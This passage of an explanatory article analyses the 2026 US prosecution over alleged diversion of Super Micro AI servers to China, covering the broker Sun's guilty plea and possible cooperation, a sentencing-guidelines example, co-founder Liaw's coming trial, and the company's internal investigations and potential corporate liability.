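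A data centre of that size is difficult to hide or fake. Super Micro's compliance team could have called the landlords named in the leases, visited the buildings and asked for evidence from the electricity supplier. The published accounts of the indictment do not say whether the team did any of this. The answers would have come from people outside Company-1, which would have been useful because Company-1 and the defendants allegedly controlled the leases, the warehouses and some of the auditors' access.

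The team could also have made these checks before Super Micro delivered the servers. By the time auditors were looking for them in a warehouse, they could at best discover that the servers were gone. A visit to an empty or non-existent data centre in early 2025 could have given Super Micro a reason to refuse the spring orders.

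## The broker's guilty plea

Sun is the only one of the three defendants who prosecutors say was filmed preparing dummy servers. He initially pleaded not guilty, as did Liaw, on 1 April 2026, according to Rubenfeld (2026), in *Supermicro cofounder, consultant plead not guilty in US AI chip diversion case*. Sun's lawyer told Judge Ramos that he was negotiating a bail package with prosecutors. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling* reported that the trial was then due to start on 2 November.

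On 8 October, Sun changed his plea to guilty on four counts. The plea became public the next day through newly unsealed court documents, according to MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion*. Sun had reached an agreement with prosecutors and expects to be sentenced on 8 September 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, which cites Bloomberg.

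A plea agreement is a contract in which a defendant pleads guilty on stated terms, which may include a promise to help prosecutors. The terms of Sun's agreement are not public, and his lawyer declined to comment. In Manhattan, the agreement is generally a letter from prosecutors to the defence that does not appear on the public docket. News reports of the plea do not quote what Sun told the judge. The hearing transcript would be the best evidence of what he admitted.

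### The fourth count

The March indictment contained three counts, so the fourth must come from a newer document. To add a serious charge, prosecutors have to go back to the grand jury unless the defendant gives up the right to an indictment and lets them file the charge themselves in a document called an "information". Defendants who have made a deal usually agree to this. AsiaOne and Constantin mention no new charges against Liaw or Chang, which suggests that prosecutors filed an information against Sun alone.

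The new charge, the fourth count, is probably conspiracy to obstruct justice, though reports disagree. AsiaOne lists four conspiracy counts, the last to obstruct justice. ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA* (2026), a Russian article, describes three conspiracies and obstruction itself. AsiaOne is the better source here because its Reuters report drew on the court filing, while ServerNews was summarising another news site in a different language.

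Neither article gives the maximum sentence for this count, which depends on the law prosecutors used. Under the general conspiracy law, it is five years. Conspiracy under the federal law against tampering with witnesses and evidence carries the same maximum as the planned crime, which can be 20 years for hiding or altering evidence. Sun's combined maximum is therefore 35 years if prosecutors used the general conspiracy law, and could be as high as 50 if they used the tampering law.

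It is also unclear what Sun agreed to obstruct. The charge may concern the December 2025 inspection, but the indictment already included that in the conspiracy to defraud the United States. Obstruction laws generally protect court cases, grand juries, federal investigations and formal agency proceedings, and a check on exported goods does not always count as one of these. The charge may instead concern something else Sun did once investigators were looking into the sales.

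### What prosecutors would have had to prove

For each conspiracy, prosecutors would have had to prove that Sun knowingly joined an agreement with at least one other person. The counts differ in what the agreement was meant to achieve:

| Conspiracy | Aim of the agreement | Alleged acts by Sun that fit |
|---|---|---|
| To violate the Export Control Reform Act | Send controlled servers to China without a licence | Helping to arrange orders through Company-1 |
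| To smuggle goods from the United States | Get goods out of the country in breach of export law | Helping to arrange orders for servers assembled in the US |
| To defraud the United States | Obstruct a government agency's work by deceit | Staging dummy servers and lying to a Commerce Department officer |
| To obstruct justice | Interfere with an investigation or official proceeding | Not publicly known |

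The export count requires prosecutors to show that Sun acted wilfully, meaning that he knew his conduct was illegal, even if he didn't know which regulation it broke. A broker who made an honest mistake about complicated rules would therefore have a defence. Prosecutors could have answered that defence by pointing to the dummy servers, since someone who thinks a sale is legal has little reason to hide where the goods went.

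"Willful blindness" is also a poor defence. The Federal Bar Association (2019) describes it as intentionally failing to learn facts that would make a person liable. A broker who suspected that servers were going to China could not protect himself by deliberately not asking.

The first two counts cover much of the same conduct, but the smuggling count is narrower. It concerns goods leaving the United States, so it applies mainly to the servers that Super Micro assembled there. The export count can also cover the re-export from Southeast Asia to China.

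The general conspiracy law also requires at least one member of the group to do something to carry out the plan. The Federal Bar Association quotes the law's wording as "any act to effect the object of the conspiracy". The act can be small and legal in itself, such as sending an email or renting a warehouse. It does not have to be Sun's own, so prosecutors could have relied on a purchase order from Company-1.

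According to AsiaOne, the indictment says that Sun made false statements to a Commerce Department officer during the December 2025 inspection. This is the most direct allegation against him on the third count. If true, he dealt with the officer himself, in addition to preparing the warehouse. AsiaOne does not say what he told the officer. Lying to a federal official is itself a crime, but the Department of Justice did not list it as a separate charge in March.

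### What Sun admitted

Before accepting a guilty plea, a federal judge must check that the defendant understands the charges and the possible penalties, and that nobody has forced him to plead. The judge must also find that the facts support the plea. Defendants usually provide those facts in a short statement prepared with their lawyers' help. The statement has to cover what makes the defendant guilty of each count and often contains little else.

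By pleading guilty, Sun admitted at least that he had agreed with someone else to send controlled servers to China without a licence, knowing this was illegal. He also admitted joining agreements to smuggle goods out of the United States and to deceive the US government. If AsiaOne's wording is right, he admitted joining a fourth agreement, to obstruct justice.

Those admissions do not cover many of the details that made the case famous. Sun could be guilty of all four counts regardless of who the Chinese customers were or whether the diverted servers were worth $510 million or $2.5 billion. He could be guilty of the export conspiracy even if no server had reached China. He may have confirmed some of these details in court or in private meetings with prosecutors, but the plea does not show that he did.

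The plea also does not establish who else was involved. Sun cannot have conspired alone, so by pleading guilty he admitted that at least one other person took part. That person could be Liaw, Chang, Broker-1 or an executive at Company-1. Defendants often plead guilty without naming anyone else, saying only that they acted "with others". The plea is therefore not an accusation against Liaw unless the transcript shows that Sun named him.

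Some headlines and summaries blur these distinctions. Tom's Hardware wrote that Sun had pleaded guilty to "the allegations against him", which could mean everything in the indictment. Constantin wrote that he pleaded guilty to helping smuggle AI servers to China. This is reasonable shorthand, but the charges he pleaded guilty to were conspiracies, and his exact words have not been reported.

Sun would find it hard to withdraw the plea. Before sentencing, a defendant must generally give the judge a "fair and just reason" for withdrawing a guilty plea, and regretting the deal is not enough. Withdrawing a plea after sentencing is even harder. If a jury acquits Liaw, that would not automatically overturn Sun's conviction, even though they were charged with the same conspiracies.

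### How cooperation works

No cooperation agreement between Sun and prosecutors has been disclosed, and Tom's Hardware says the details of any such agreement remain secret. Many defendants plead guilty without promising to help prosecutors, because they expect a shorter sentence than they would get after losing at trial.

A defendant who wants to cooperate usually starts by meeting prosecutors with a lawyer present. The two sides sign an agreement that limits how the government can use the defendant's statements but does not give full immunity. Prosecutors then check the account against messages, bank records and other evidence to decide whether the defendant is truthful and knows enough to be useful.

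If prosecutors are satisfied, they may offer a cooperation agreement. The defendant pleads guilty and promises to answer questions, hand over evidence and testify if asked. In return, prosecutors promise to tell the judge about the help and, if it has been substantial, to file a motion that allows a lower sentence. They do not promise a particular sentence.

In practice the defendant takes most of the risk, because the guilty plea comes first and the reward much later. If prosecutors decide that the defendant has lied or held something back, they can refuse to file the motion, and courts rarely force them to. The guilty plea normally still stands. This gives the defendant a strong reason to tell the truth, but also a reason to say what prosecutors seem to want to hear.

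Sun could be a useful witness if he did what prosecutors allege. He could explain how the brokers found customers in China, who arranged the dummy servers and what the encrypted messages meant. He might also help investigators pursue people they have not charged, including Broker-1 and the executives at Company-1.

### Signs that Sun may be cooperating

The sentencing date is 11 months after the plea. Federal courts often sentence defendants within three to six months, which gives probation officers time to write a report on the defendant and lawyers time to respond. When a defendant is cooperating, judges usually wait until the defendant has finished testifying, so that the sentence can reflect all of the defendant's help. Waiting also helps prosecutors, because a witness who has not been sentenced still has a reason to keep the agreement.

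The delay may have other causes. The case involves evidence from several countries, and the judge may want to hear the trial evidence before deciding how important Sun's role was. Sun's lawyers may have asked for more time. Courts often move sentencing dates, so September 2027 may not be final.

The fourth count is perhaps a stronger sign that Sun is cooperating. In a typical plea bargain, the defendant pleads guilty to some charges and prosecutors drop the rest. Sun pleaded guilty to all three original charges and one more. Manhattan prosecutors generally expect cooperating defendants to admit all their crimes and plead guilty to the serious ones, partly so that defence lawyers cannot surprise prosecutors with an undisclosed crime at trial. An extra count would fit that practice, but prosecutors may have been planning to add the charge anyway and refused a deal without it.

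The sealed documents are weaker evidence of cooperation. Courts sometimes seal a cooperating defendant's plea to protect him or to keep an investigation secret, but this plea was public within about a day of the hearing.

These signs make cooperation plausible, and the extra count is hard to explain in an ordinary plea bargain. Firmer evidence would be Sun's name on a list of trial witnesses, a motion from prosecutors for a lower sentence, or a court filing that mentions cooperation.

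### A sentencing example

Federal judges start with the sentencing guidelines, which recommend a range of months based on the crime and the defendant's criminal record. Judges must calculate the range correctly, but since the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Booker* (2005) they have not had to follow it.

The example below is not a prediction of Sun's sentence. It uses the November 2025 Guidelines Manual and assumes that Sun has no criminal record, which public reports do not confirm. The court will normally use the edition in force on the day of sentencing, so later changes could affect the result.

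| Step | Offence level |
|---|---|
| Evading national-security export controls | 26 |
| Obstructing justice | +2 |
| Accepting responsibility and pleading guilty in good time | −3 |
| **Total** | **25** |

For someone with little or no criminal record, level 25 gives a range of 57 to 71 months, or roughly five to six years. Without the reduction for accepting responsibility, the level would be 28 and the range 78 to 97 months, so pleading guilty shortens the range by about two years in this example.

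Defendants who receive the obstruction increase do not usually also receive the reduction for accepting responsibility, because trying to hide a crime suggests that they have not accepted responsibility for it. The guidelines allow both in extraordinary cases, and Sun could argue that his qualifies because any obstruction ended long before he pleaded guilty. One of the reduction's three levels also normally requires prosecutors to agree that he pleaded early enough to spare them from preparing for trial, which they may have to do for Liaw anyway.

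A defendant with no previous convictions can often get another two levels off, which would bring the example down to 46 to 57 months. If the judge found that Sun had organised or supervised other people, the level would rise and he would lose that first-offender reduction. Prosecutors' description of him as a "fixer" doesn't settle this, because under the guidelines the increase depends on what a defendant did, and a fixer may have been following someone else's instructions.

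The starting level matters most, and Sun's lawyers could dispute it. The guidelines set it at 26 for evading "national security controls" but at 14 for many other export violations. The Commerce Control List gives "regional stability" as a reason for controlling advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, but does not use its separate "national security" label for these entries. If the judge started at 14, the same adjustments would produce a range of 12 to 18 months.

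Prosecutors would have a good answer, because the government introduced these controls to protect national security, whatever label the list uses, and appeals courts have read the phrase broadly in some embargo cases. Level 26 therefore seems the more likely starting point. The two sides may have settled the question in the plea agreement, although that would not bind the judge.

The value of the servers does not change the offence level. In a fraud case, the guidelines raise the level as the loss grows, but the export guideline has no such scale. Someone who evaded national-security controls would start at level 26 whether they exported one server or thousands. The judge can still consider the amount of trade and the sophistication of the scheme when choosing a sentence.

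If Sun cooperates and prosecutors file a motion for "substantial assistance", the judge can sentence him below the 57-to-71-month range. Under the guidelines, judges consider how useful, truthful and timely the help was, and whether it put the defendant or his family in danger. The size of the reduction isn't fixed. Halving the bottom of the range would give about 28 months, but the reduction could be much smaller, or large enough that Sun would serve no more time in prison.

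The export count alone has a maximum sentence of 20 years. The range in the example is roughly a quarter to a third of that, before any credit for cooperation. News reports often add up the maximum sentences for every count, but judges usually let defendants serve sentences for closely related crimes at the same time. The maximum is a poor guide to the sentence a first-time offender who pleads guilty is likely to receive.

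The federal system has no parole, but prisoners can earn up to 54 days off for each year of their sentence through good conduct. With full credit, Sun would serve about 49 months of a 57-month sentence. Any time he has already spent in custody on these charges would normally count toward the sentence. Tom's Hardware reported in April that his bail was still under negotiation, and AsiaOne and Constantin do not mention whether he was free when he pleaded guilty.

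Besides sending Sun to prison, the court can fine him and order him to give up money he made from the crimes, although prosecutors have not publicly said how much he made. BIS can bar people convicted of export crimes from taking part in US exports for up to ten years. Sun, a citizen of Taiwan, could also be deported, because US immigration law allows the government to remove foreigners who violate export laws.

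## The co-founder's denial and the trial to come

Liaw is the only defendant now heading for trial. He denies all three charges in the March indictment, and the court plans to try him in March 2027.

### What prosecutors say Liaw did

Prosecutors accuse Liaw of working on both sides of the sales. He allegedly dealt with the brokers and told executives at Company-1 what to order, and also helped get the orders approved and the compliance team's holds lifted inside Super Micro. Gerut (2026) writes in *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* that the indictment portrays him as the mastermind. The Department of Justice's press release describes Liaw and Chang directing Company-1's executives together and does not use the word "mastermind".

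Most of what is public about Liaw's own conduct comes from messages that prosecutors quote in the indictment. These include his texts about the May 2025 deadline and his replies to news of smuggling arrests, but an exchange from August 2025 may matter more. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) reports that after Super Micro audited Company-1 that month, Sun texted Liaw that the audit had run smoothly and had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw replied, "That's spectacular!" and was placing new orders within days.

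If Liaw knew that the units were dummy servers, he was celebrating a fraud on his own company's compliance team, but if he thought they were real, he was a sales executive hearing good news about a large customer. Gerut quotes no message in which anyone tells Liaw about the dummies. Sun did say that the staging would need about 100 people, forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse, but Gerut does not report whom Sun told. If Sun told Liaw, Liaw would find it much harder to say that he knew nothing.

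Even the innocent reading is awkward for Liaw. At $500,000 each, 2,107 AI servers would have cost more than $1 billion, and Sun wrote in his text that they were in warehouses, where they were earning nothing. Liaw could say he believed Company-1 was waiting for a data centre to open, but he would then have to explain why it needed more servers within days.

Prosecutors say the motive was sales. The Stack's *Super Micro exec arrested for inappropriate hairdryer use* reports that Liaw controlled Super Micro shares worth $464 million. A one per cent rise in the share price was therefore worth about $4.6 million to him. Neither the Justice Department's release nor Gerut's articles mention any payment to him from the brokers or the Chinese customers. His lawyers could argue that a man that rich had no reason to risk everything for one customer. The shares fell by about a third the day after the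 charges became public.

Liaw had left Super Micro before, after an accounting scandal in 2018. He came back as an adviser in May 2021 and rejoined the board in December 2023. The sales to Company-1 in the indictment date from 2024 onward. The jury may never hear about the scandal, because prosecutors generally cannot use a defendant's past to suggest that he tends to break rules.

### Bail, the subpoena and the new trial date

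Liaw got bail soon after his arrest in California, while Sun stayed in custody awaiting a hearing, Scannell reported for CNN. Liaw was free on a $5 million bond when he pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars*. A bail bond is a promise to pay the court if the defendant fails to appear, and courts often accept property or other people's signatures as security, so Liaw may not have handed over $5 million.

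Judge Ramos first set the trial for 2 November 2026. At a hearing on 10 June, Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, an order to produce evidence. The lawyer said the company's response could include documents material to the defence. *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reported that day that the court had moved the trial to March 2027. In August, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) also gave March as the trial month, but neither article gives a day.

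The US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, which is prosecuting Liaw, sent the subpoena to request documents and information about him and others named in the indictment. In a 1985 case about a subpoena to a defence lawyer, the federal appeals court in New York held that prosecutors may not use a grand jury subpoena mainly to prepare for trial on an existing indictment. They may use one to investigate new charges or new suspects. The subpoena therefore suggests that prosecutors were still investigating something beyond the March charges, though they may never charge anyone else.

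The delay could help Liaw because federal rules require prosecutors to share documents they hold that are material to preparing the defence. Once Super Micro hands over its records, his lawyers can ask for them too. They presumably hope to find emails showing that other executives knew about the sales to Company-1 and considered them legal, though the records could also hurt him.

A request for more time reveals little about what Liaw will say happened. His lawyer did not respond to Gerut in August. Defendants do not have to give their account before or during trial, and staying silent beforehand gives prosecutors less time to prepare a response.

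Liaw also had reason to be careful with Super Micro's own investigators, because the company could choose to give prosecutors anything he told its lawyers. Brian Burke, a litigator who has led hundreds of internal investigations, told Gerut that the investigators would probably want to speak to Liaw, but that he and his lawyer could decide whether to do so, since he no longer worked there.

### What a jury would have to find

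Prosecutors must prove the same things against Liaw as against Sun: that there was an agreement to commit each crime, that he knowingly joined it and, for the export count, that he acted wilfully.

Prosecutors' main evidence of an agreement appears to be the encrypted messages about how many servers Company-1 should order and where in China they should go. Prosecutors do not need to show a written contract or a meeting where everyone agreed. But selling goods to a customer who breaks the law is not in itself a conspiracy. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court held that people who sold sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers had not joined a conspiracy merely by supplying them.

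Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*, the court upheld the conviction of a drug company that had sold a doctor far more morphine than he could lawfully use. Morphine was restricted, and the company had encouraged large orders over several years. AI servers are legally closer to the morphine than to the sugar, because a buyer in China needs a licensed supplier. Liaw's texts urging Company-1 to hurry would help prosecutors make the comparison.

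The hardest question to settle at trial will probably be whether Liaw knowingly joined the scheme. His lawyers could accept that someone sent servers to China and argue that Chang, Sun and Company-1 hid it from him. The indictment gives this argument some support, since it attributes several of the deceptions inside Super Micro to Chang, including arranging the "friendly" auditor. Gerut reports that this auditor was a Super Micro employee who inspected Company-1 in the 2024 audit, so the allegation is separate from the one about the entertainment in August 2025.

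Prosecutors could best answer Liaw's denial with messages in which he himself discussed addresses in China. The Department of Justice says that "the defendants" discussed such addresses with brokers and Company-1's executives, but does not say who wrote or received each message. If Liaw was in those conversations, he could hardly claim he thought the servers were staying in Southeast Asia.

If the co-founder only suspected the truth and avoided asking, that would partly help prosecutors. The federal appeals court in New York explained in *United States v. Ferrarini* (2000) that jurors may treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge of a conspiracy's illegal aims, but not as proof that the defendant chose to take part.

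The strongest public evidence that Liaw acted wilfully is that he received news about people accused of smuggling the same kind of chips and kept working on orders. Prosecutors might also point out that Super Micro pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai. None of the founders faced charges in that case, and Judge Ramos could exclude the earlier plea as unfair to Liaw. If the jury heard about it, Liaw would struggle to argue that he didn't know a shipment through a third country could be illegal.

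The charge of conspiring to defraud the United States looks harder to prove against Liaw than against Sun. The dummies used in August deceived Super Micro's auditors, who do not work for the government. Published accounts of the December inspection describe Sun and Broker-1, not Liaw, preparing the warehouse. But prosecutors say the defendants exchanged messages about hiding the scheme from US authorities, and a conspirator need not take part in every step. The jury will decide each count separately and could convict Liaw on one while acquitting him on another.

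### Sun's plea and possible testimony

Sun's guilty plea is not evidence that Liaw is guilty. Sun may have had his own reasons to make a deal, and Liaw's lawyers had no chance to question him when he pleaded guilty. Federal courts in New York used to let prosecutors read a conspirator's plea statement to a jury to help prove that a conspiracy existed. In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors generally cannot use such statements unless the defendant can cross-examine the person who made them.

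If Sun does not testify, prosecutors should not be able to use his plea against Liaw. If he does testify, the jurors will almost certainly hear about it, probably from prosecutors, who would rather mention it before the defence does. The judge would tell the jurors to consider it only when deciding whether to believe Sun.

It is unclear whether Sun has promised to testify. Without such a promise, he could probably refuse to answer many questions. The Supreme Court held in *Mitchell v. United States* (1999) that a defendant who pleads guilty keeps the right to silence until sentencing, and Sun is due to be sentenced about six months after Liaw's trial starts. Prosecutors could obtain an order forcing him to answer by guaranteeing not to use his answers against him, but an unwilling witness would be a risk.

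As a willing witness, Sun could fill the largest gap in the public evidence by saying whether Liaw knew that the 2,107 units were dummies. He could also say whether Liaw knew about the plans for the December inspection.

Liaw's lawyers could base much of their cross-examination of Sun on the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Sun told the BIS officer in December that his name was "Michael" and that he worked for Company-1's law firm. The lawyers could ask why anyone should believe a man who lied to a federal official about his name, especially if he now hopes prosecutors will help him get a shorter sentence. Under *Giglio v. United States* (1972), prosecutors would have to tell the defence about any promises they had made to Sun.

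Federal juries can convict on an accomplice's testimony alone, but judges warn them to treat it with caution, and prosecutors usually seek corroborating evidence. The warehouse footage would support Sun's account of his own role more than his account of Liaw's, because the Justice Department identifies only Sun and Broker-1 in the images it has published. To corroborate what Sun said about Liaw, prosecutors would need Liaw's messages or orders, or another witness.

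### Which messages the jury could read

Prosecutors can use Liaw's own messages against him. Other people's messages are harder to use because courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the trial that one side offers to prove that its contents are true. Courts make an exception for statements that a conspirator makes during the conspiracy to advance it.

To use that exception, prosecutors must convince the judge that, more likely than not, a conspiracy existed and both Liaw and the message's writer belonged to it. The Supreme Court held in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987) that the judge may consider the disputed statement itself, though the current rules also require some other evidence. The writer does not have to be a defendant, so messages from Broker-1 or Company-1's executives could qualify.

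Sun's report on the August audit would probably qualify for the hearsay exception for co-conspirators' statements, since conspirators need to keep each other informed. Gossip would not qualify, nor would anything Sun told investigators after his arrest. Prosecutors may not need the exception for the Company-1 executive's message, "I'm very concerned Wally", because they could use it only to show that Liaw had been warned.

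Encryption protects messages as they travel between phones, but investigators who get into either phone can read them. Prosecutors could then use the messages in court, though they would still have to show who wrote each one.

### Chang's absence

Chang has most likely not entered a plea. In its report on the 1 April hearing, Tom's Hardware listed only Liaw and Sun as pleading not guilty and said that Chang was not in US custody. The Justice Department has also described him as a fugitive, and Constantin reported in October that he had not appeared in court.

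Bloomberg reported in May that Chang had pleaded not guilty. This is possible, because a judge can let a defendant plead in writing without attending, but it would be unusual for a fugitive. Bloomberg may have applied the other two men's pleas to all three. The Stack reported in March that Chang was among those arrested, which contradicts the Justice Department's press release.

The Chang in the Manhattan case shares a surname with a suspect in Taiwan's own investigation of Super Micro exports. Prosecutors in Taiwan questioned that man, who worked for Nvidia, in July 2026, and local media said they had detained him, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan detains Nvidia employee in Super Micro probe, Taiwan media says* (2026).

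The Justice Department did not say where the fugitive was. If he is in Taiwan, he does not need to hide, because the United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan and cannot easily force him to come.

Federal courts cannot start a trial without the defendant, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Crosby v. United States* (1993). Unless Chang appears before March, Liaw will face the jury alone. His lawyers could blame Chang for the false leases and the "friendly" auditor without Chang there to contradict them. Prosecutors could use any of Chang's messages that met the conspiracy exception, and the defence could not question him about them. The charges against Chang would remain open whatever the jury decided about Liaw.

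## Super Micro's account and the investigations of its sales

Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, so the jury at Liaw's trial will not decide whether the company itself broke the law. Its executives say the three defendants deceived the company. Investigators in Taiwan, Singapore and the United States have looked into other sales of its servers.

### What the company says happened

Super Micro announced on 19 March 2026, the day the court unsealed the indictment, that it had put Liaw and Chang on administrative leave and ended Sun's contract. It said it had been cooperating with the government's investigation. Liaw resigned from the board the next day, leaving eight directors (Supermicro, 2026).

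Five days after the charges became public, Super Micro's chief executive wrote in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (Liang, 2026) that the company appeared to be "a victim of the elaborate schemes orchestrated by these individuals". He said the schemes had fooled federal authorities as well as Super Micro's compliance team, and that none of the three men was still connected with the company. He also promoted Deanna Luna to acting chief compliance officer.

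Liang's account and the indictment agree on one central point, that the defendants deceived the compliance team. But Liaw denies the charges, and he was a director and senior executive of the company he is accused of deceiving. Whether Super Micro was a victim depends partly on who else at the company knew about the alleged deception.

### The board's investigation

On 7 April, Super Micro confirmed that two independent directors, Scott Angel and Tally Liu, were leading an investigation. Angel, a former Deloitte audit partner, joined the board in 2025, and Liu chairs its audit committee. The independent directors hired the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson, which hired the consultancy AlixPartners, according to Super Micro. The National Law Review reported that the inquiry would cover the company's trade compliance programme and the events behind the indictment.

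This kept Liang and his wife, Sara Liu, from controlling the inquiry. The couple founded the company with Liaw, and both sit on the board. Angel had also arrived too late to have overseen the first sales to Company-1. But the investigators still worked for the board of the company they were examining and could not force outsiders to talk. Unlike prosecutors, who can get a warrant to search a suspect's phone, a law firm usually has to rely on company records and what employees choose to tell it. That is a serious handicap when the people involved allegedly used encrypted apps.

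Supermicro (2026) announced the results in a press release on 20 August. The investigators had reviewed the sales in the indictment and a selection of sales to other customers who bought restricted products. These were the main findings:

| Subject | Finding |
|---|---|
| Senior management | No evidence that any current member knew of the alleged scheme or of any actual diversion by the company |
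| Customers | No finding that the company directly sold controlled products to known restricted parties or locations |
| Accounts | No evidence that possible diversion had made earlier financial statements unreliable |
| Compliance staff | Acted in good faith, with management's support, to reduce the risk of diversion |

The first finding clears Liang and the other senior managers serving in August, as far as the investigators' evidence went. It does not cover Liaw, who had left, or more junior managers.

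The second finding covers only direct sales to known restricted buyers. Prosecutors say the servers reached China through Company-1, so the finding could be correct even if every allegation in the indictment were true. Gerut left out the words "directly" and "known" when summarising the finding in Fortune, which made it sound like a broader clearance.

The finding about compliance staff is also hard to reconcile with the indictment's allegation that Liaw, then a senior manager, pressed the compliance team to release shipments. If he did, not all of management supported the team.

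Super Micro said it had taken "several personnel actions", including dismissals, against employees in sales, technical support and business development. It said these employees had broken company policies or its code of conduct, but did not name them or say how many there were. The dismissals suggest that the investigators found problems beyond the three defendants, though an employee can break company policy without committing a crime or knowing about one.

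The investigators' advisers also helped the independent directors draft recommendations for improving export compliance, and the board adopted all of them. Super Micro had already put some into effect, and the independent directors are to oversee the rest. The company did not describe the changes, so outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether auditors now switch servers on or whether a senior salesman can still press the compliance team to release a shipment.

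Companies often keep the full results of such investigations private. Communications with lawyers are generally confidential, and publishing a detailed report could help shareholders suing the company obtain more of the underlying material. A company can still give prosecutors the facts without publishing them. Mark Newman, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, was unimpressed by the August announcement and told Gerut that Super Micro had "basically said, 'nothing to see here'".

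In a July update on its sales, Supermicro had warned investors that the investigation could affect its forecasts and the results it had already reported. The announced finding about the accounts meant that the company did not expect to restate those results because of diversion.

### Liaw's position and the growth of Company-1

Liaw's seniority is the hardest fact to reconcile with the company's account. He sat on the board, which was supposed to supervise management, and held a senior sales post. He kept both positions until he was charged, about seven months after BIS asked for a halt to shipments to Company-1. His colleagues may have had no reason to suspect him, because the request concerned the customer, and a dishonest customer can also deceive its supplier's salespeople.

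Company-1 had also become too large a customer for Super Micro to overlook. Its purchases of about $2.5 billion over two years averaged more than $300 million a quarter, three times what it spent in the spring of 2024. Super Micro's total revenue was $21.97 billion in the year to June 2025, according to an Associated Press earnings report, about 47 per cent more than the year before. Company-1's orders therefore seem to have grown much faster than the rest of the business.

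Senior executives would normally keep track of a customer of that size, especially when they had to decide who would get scarce GPUs. But an executive could have followed every order closely and still believed that Company-1 was filling data centres in Southeast Asia. It would be more useful to know what Liaw and Chang told the people who approved those orders, and whether anyone asked why one customer needed so many servers. Super Micro did not publish any of that information in August.

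### Earlier warnings about the company

The 2026 investigation was the second in two years to clear Super Micro's management. In 2024 the company's auditor, EY, resigned partway through an audit after raising concerns about management's integrity and the way the company was run. A special board committee then investigated with the law firm Cooley and the forensic accountants Secretariat Advisors. In December, Fortune (2024) reported that the committee had found no evidence of misconduct by management or the board.

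That committee also reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at Super Micro had tried to evade the rules or knew of any diversion, according to Gerut. Prosecutors now say the scheme was under way at the time. Super Micro had paused shipments to Company-1 in October 2024, about two months before the committee's findings became public.

It is unclear whether any of the 11 transactions involved Company-1. If any did, the reviewers missed the alleged scheme; otherwise, they left out a fast-growing customer whose shipments the compliance team had recently stopped, although they may have chosen their sample before the pause. The 2024 finding of "no evidence" may therefore mean little, because it rests on a small number of sales.

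The committee also recommended "immediately" replacing the chief financial officer, David Weigand, with someone who had more experience at large public companies, but Weigand was still in the job 20 months later. That is a reason to wait for results before giving Super Micro much credit for its new compliance measures, even though the board has adopted the latest recommendations in full.

Super Micro has also had trouble with its accounting controls, the checks meant to catch errors before the accounts are published. Particle.news' *Super Micro Slides as 10-K Reiterates Material Weaknesses in Financial Controls* reported that the company said these controls were ineffective as of 30 June 2025 because of "material weaknesses". A material weakness is a flaw serious enough that a large error could go unnoticed. Under US auditing standards, an auditor that finds one must give an adverse opinion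 on the company's controls.

The adverse opinion on controls is relevant mainly because Liang described Super Micro's compliance programme as "robust", and the company had been slow to fix weaknesses in another part of its controls. The opinion does not mean that the accounts are wrong, since an auditor can criticise a company's controls and still approve its accounts. It also does not mean that the export checks failed, since different staff usually run those.

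Super Micro also had earlier accounting problems. The Nasdaq stock exchange once delisted the company after an investigation into its accounts, and in 2020 Super Micro paid $17.5 million to settle with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator.

The company's 2006 guilty plea over exports to Iran through Dubai is closer to the present case. Super Micro has become a far larger business since then, but the plea makes it harder for the company to argue that it had no reason to expect diversion through a third country.

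### When a company is guilty of its employees' crimes

A company cannot form an intention of its own, so American courts attribute the acts and knowledge of its employees to it. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railway whose managers had paid illegal rebates to a customer. Federal courts have since applied the same approach to most crimes. Prosecutors generally have to prove three things:

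- An employee or other agent of the company committed the crime.
- The agent was doing the kind of work the company had given them to do.
- The agent meant to benefit the company, at least in part.

Prosecutors do not have to show that the chief executive knew, that the board approved or that the company had poor rules. In *United States v. Ionia Management* (2009), the federal appeals court in New York upheld the conviction of a shipping company whose crew had dumped oily waste at sea and hidden it from inspectors. The court refused to require prosecutors to prove that the company lacked an effective compliance programme.

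If a jury finds that Liaw joined the conspiracy, prosecutors could also have a plausible case against Super Micro. Selling servers was part of his job, and the sales brought the company a great deal of revenue. The August findings would be a weak defence, because a company can be guilty because of one executive's crime even if all the others were honest. Sun was a contractor, but a contractor can also be a company's agent if the company has authorised them to act for it.

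Super Micro's best legal argument would be that Liaw and Chang were working for someone else, either the brokers or Company-1. In *Standard Oil Company of Texas v. United States* (1962), an appeals court overturned a company's convictions because its employees had acted to benefit an outsider rather than their employer. But a company can be liable even if its employees meant only partly to benefit it. Prosecutors say the aim was to drive sales, so it may be enough that Liaw wanted Super Micro to earn more.

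Prosecutors charge far fewer companies than the law would allow. Under Justice Department policy, they consider how serious and widespread the wrongdoing was, whether management took part, the company's record, its compliance programme, and whether it reported the problem and cooperated. They also consider the harm that charges would do to employees and shareholders who did nothing wrong. Liaw's seniority would count against Super Micro, while its audits, cooperation and dismissal of employees would count in its favour if prosecutors found them genuine.

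Prosecutors can also settle with a company through a deferred prosecution agreement, in which they file charges but agree to drop them if the company pays a penalty and meets other conditions for a set period. This can spare the company some of the consequences of a conviction.

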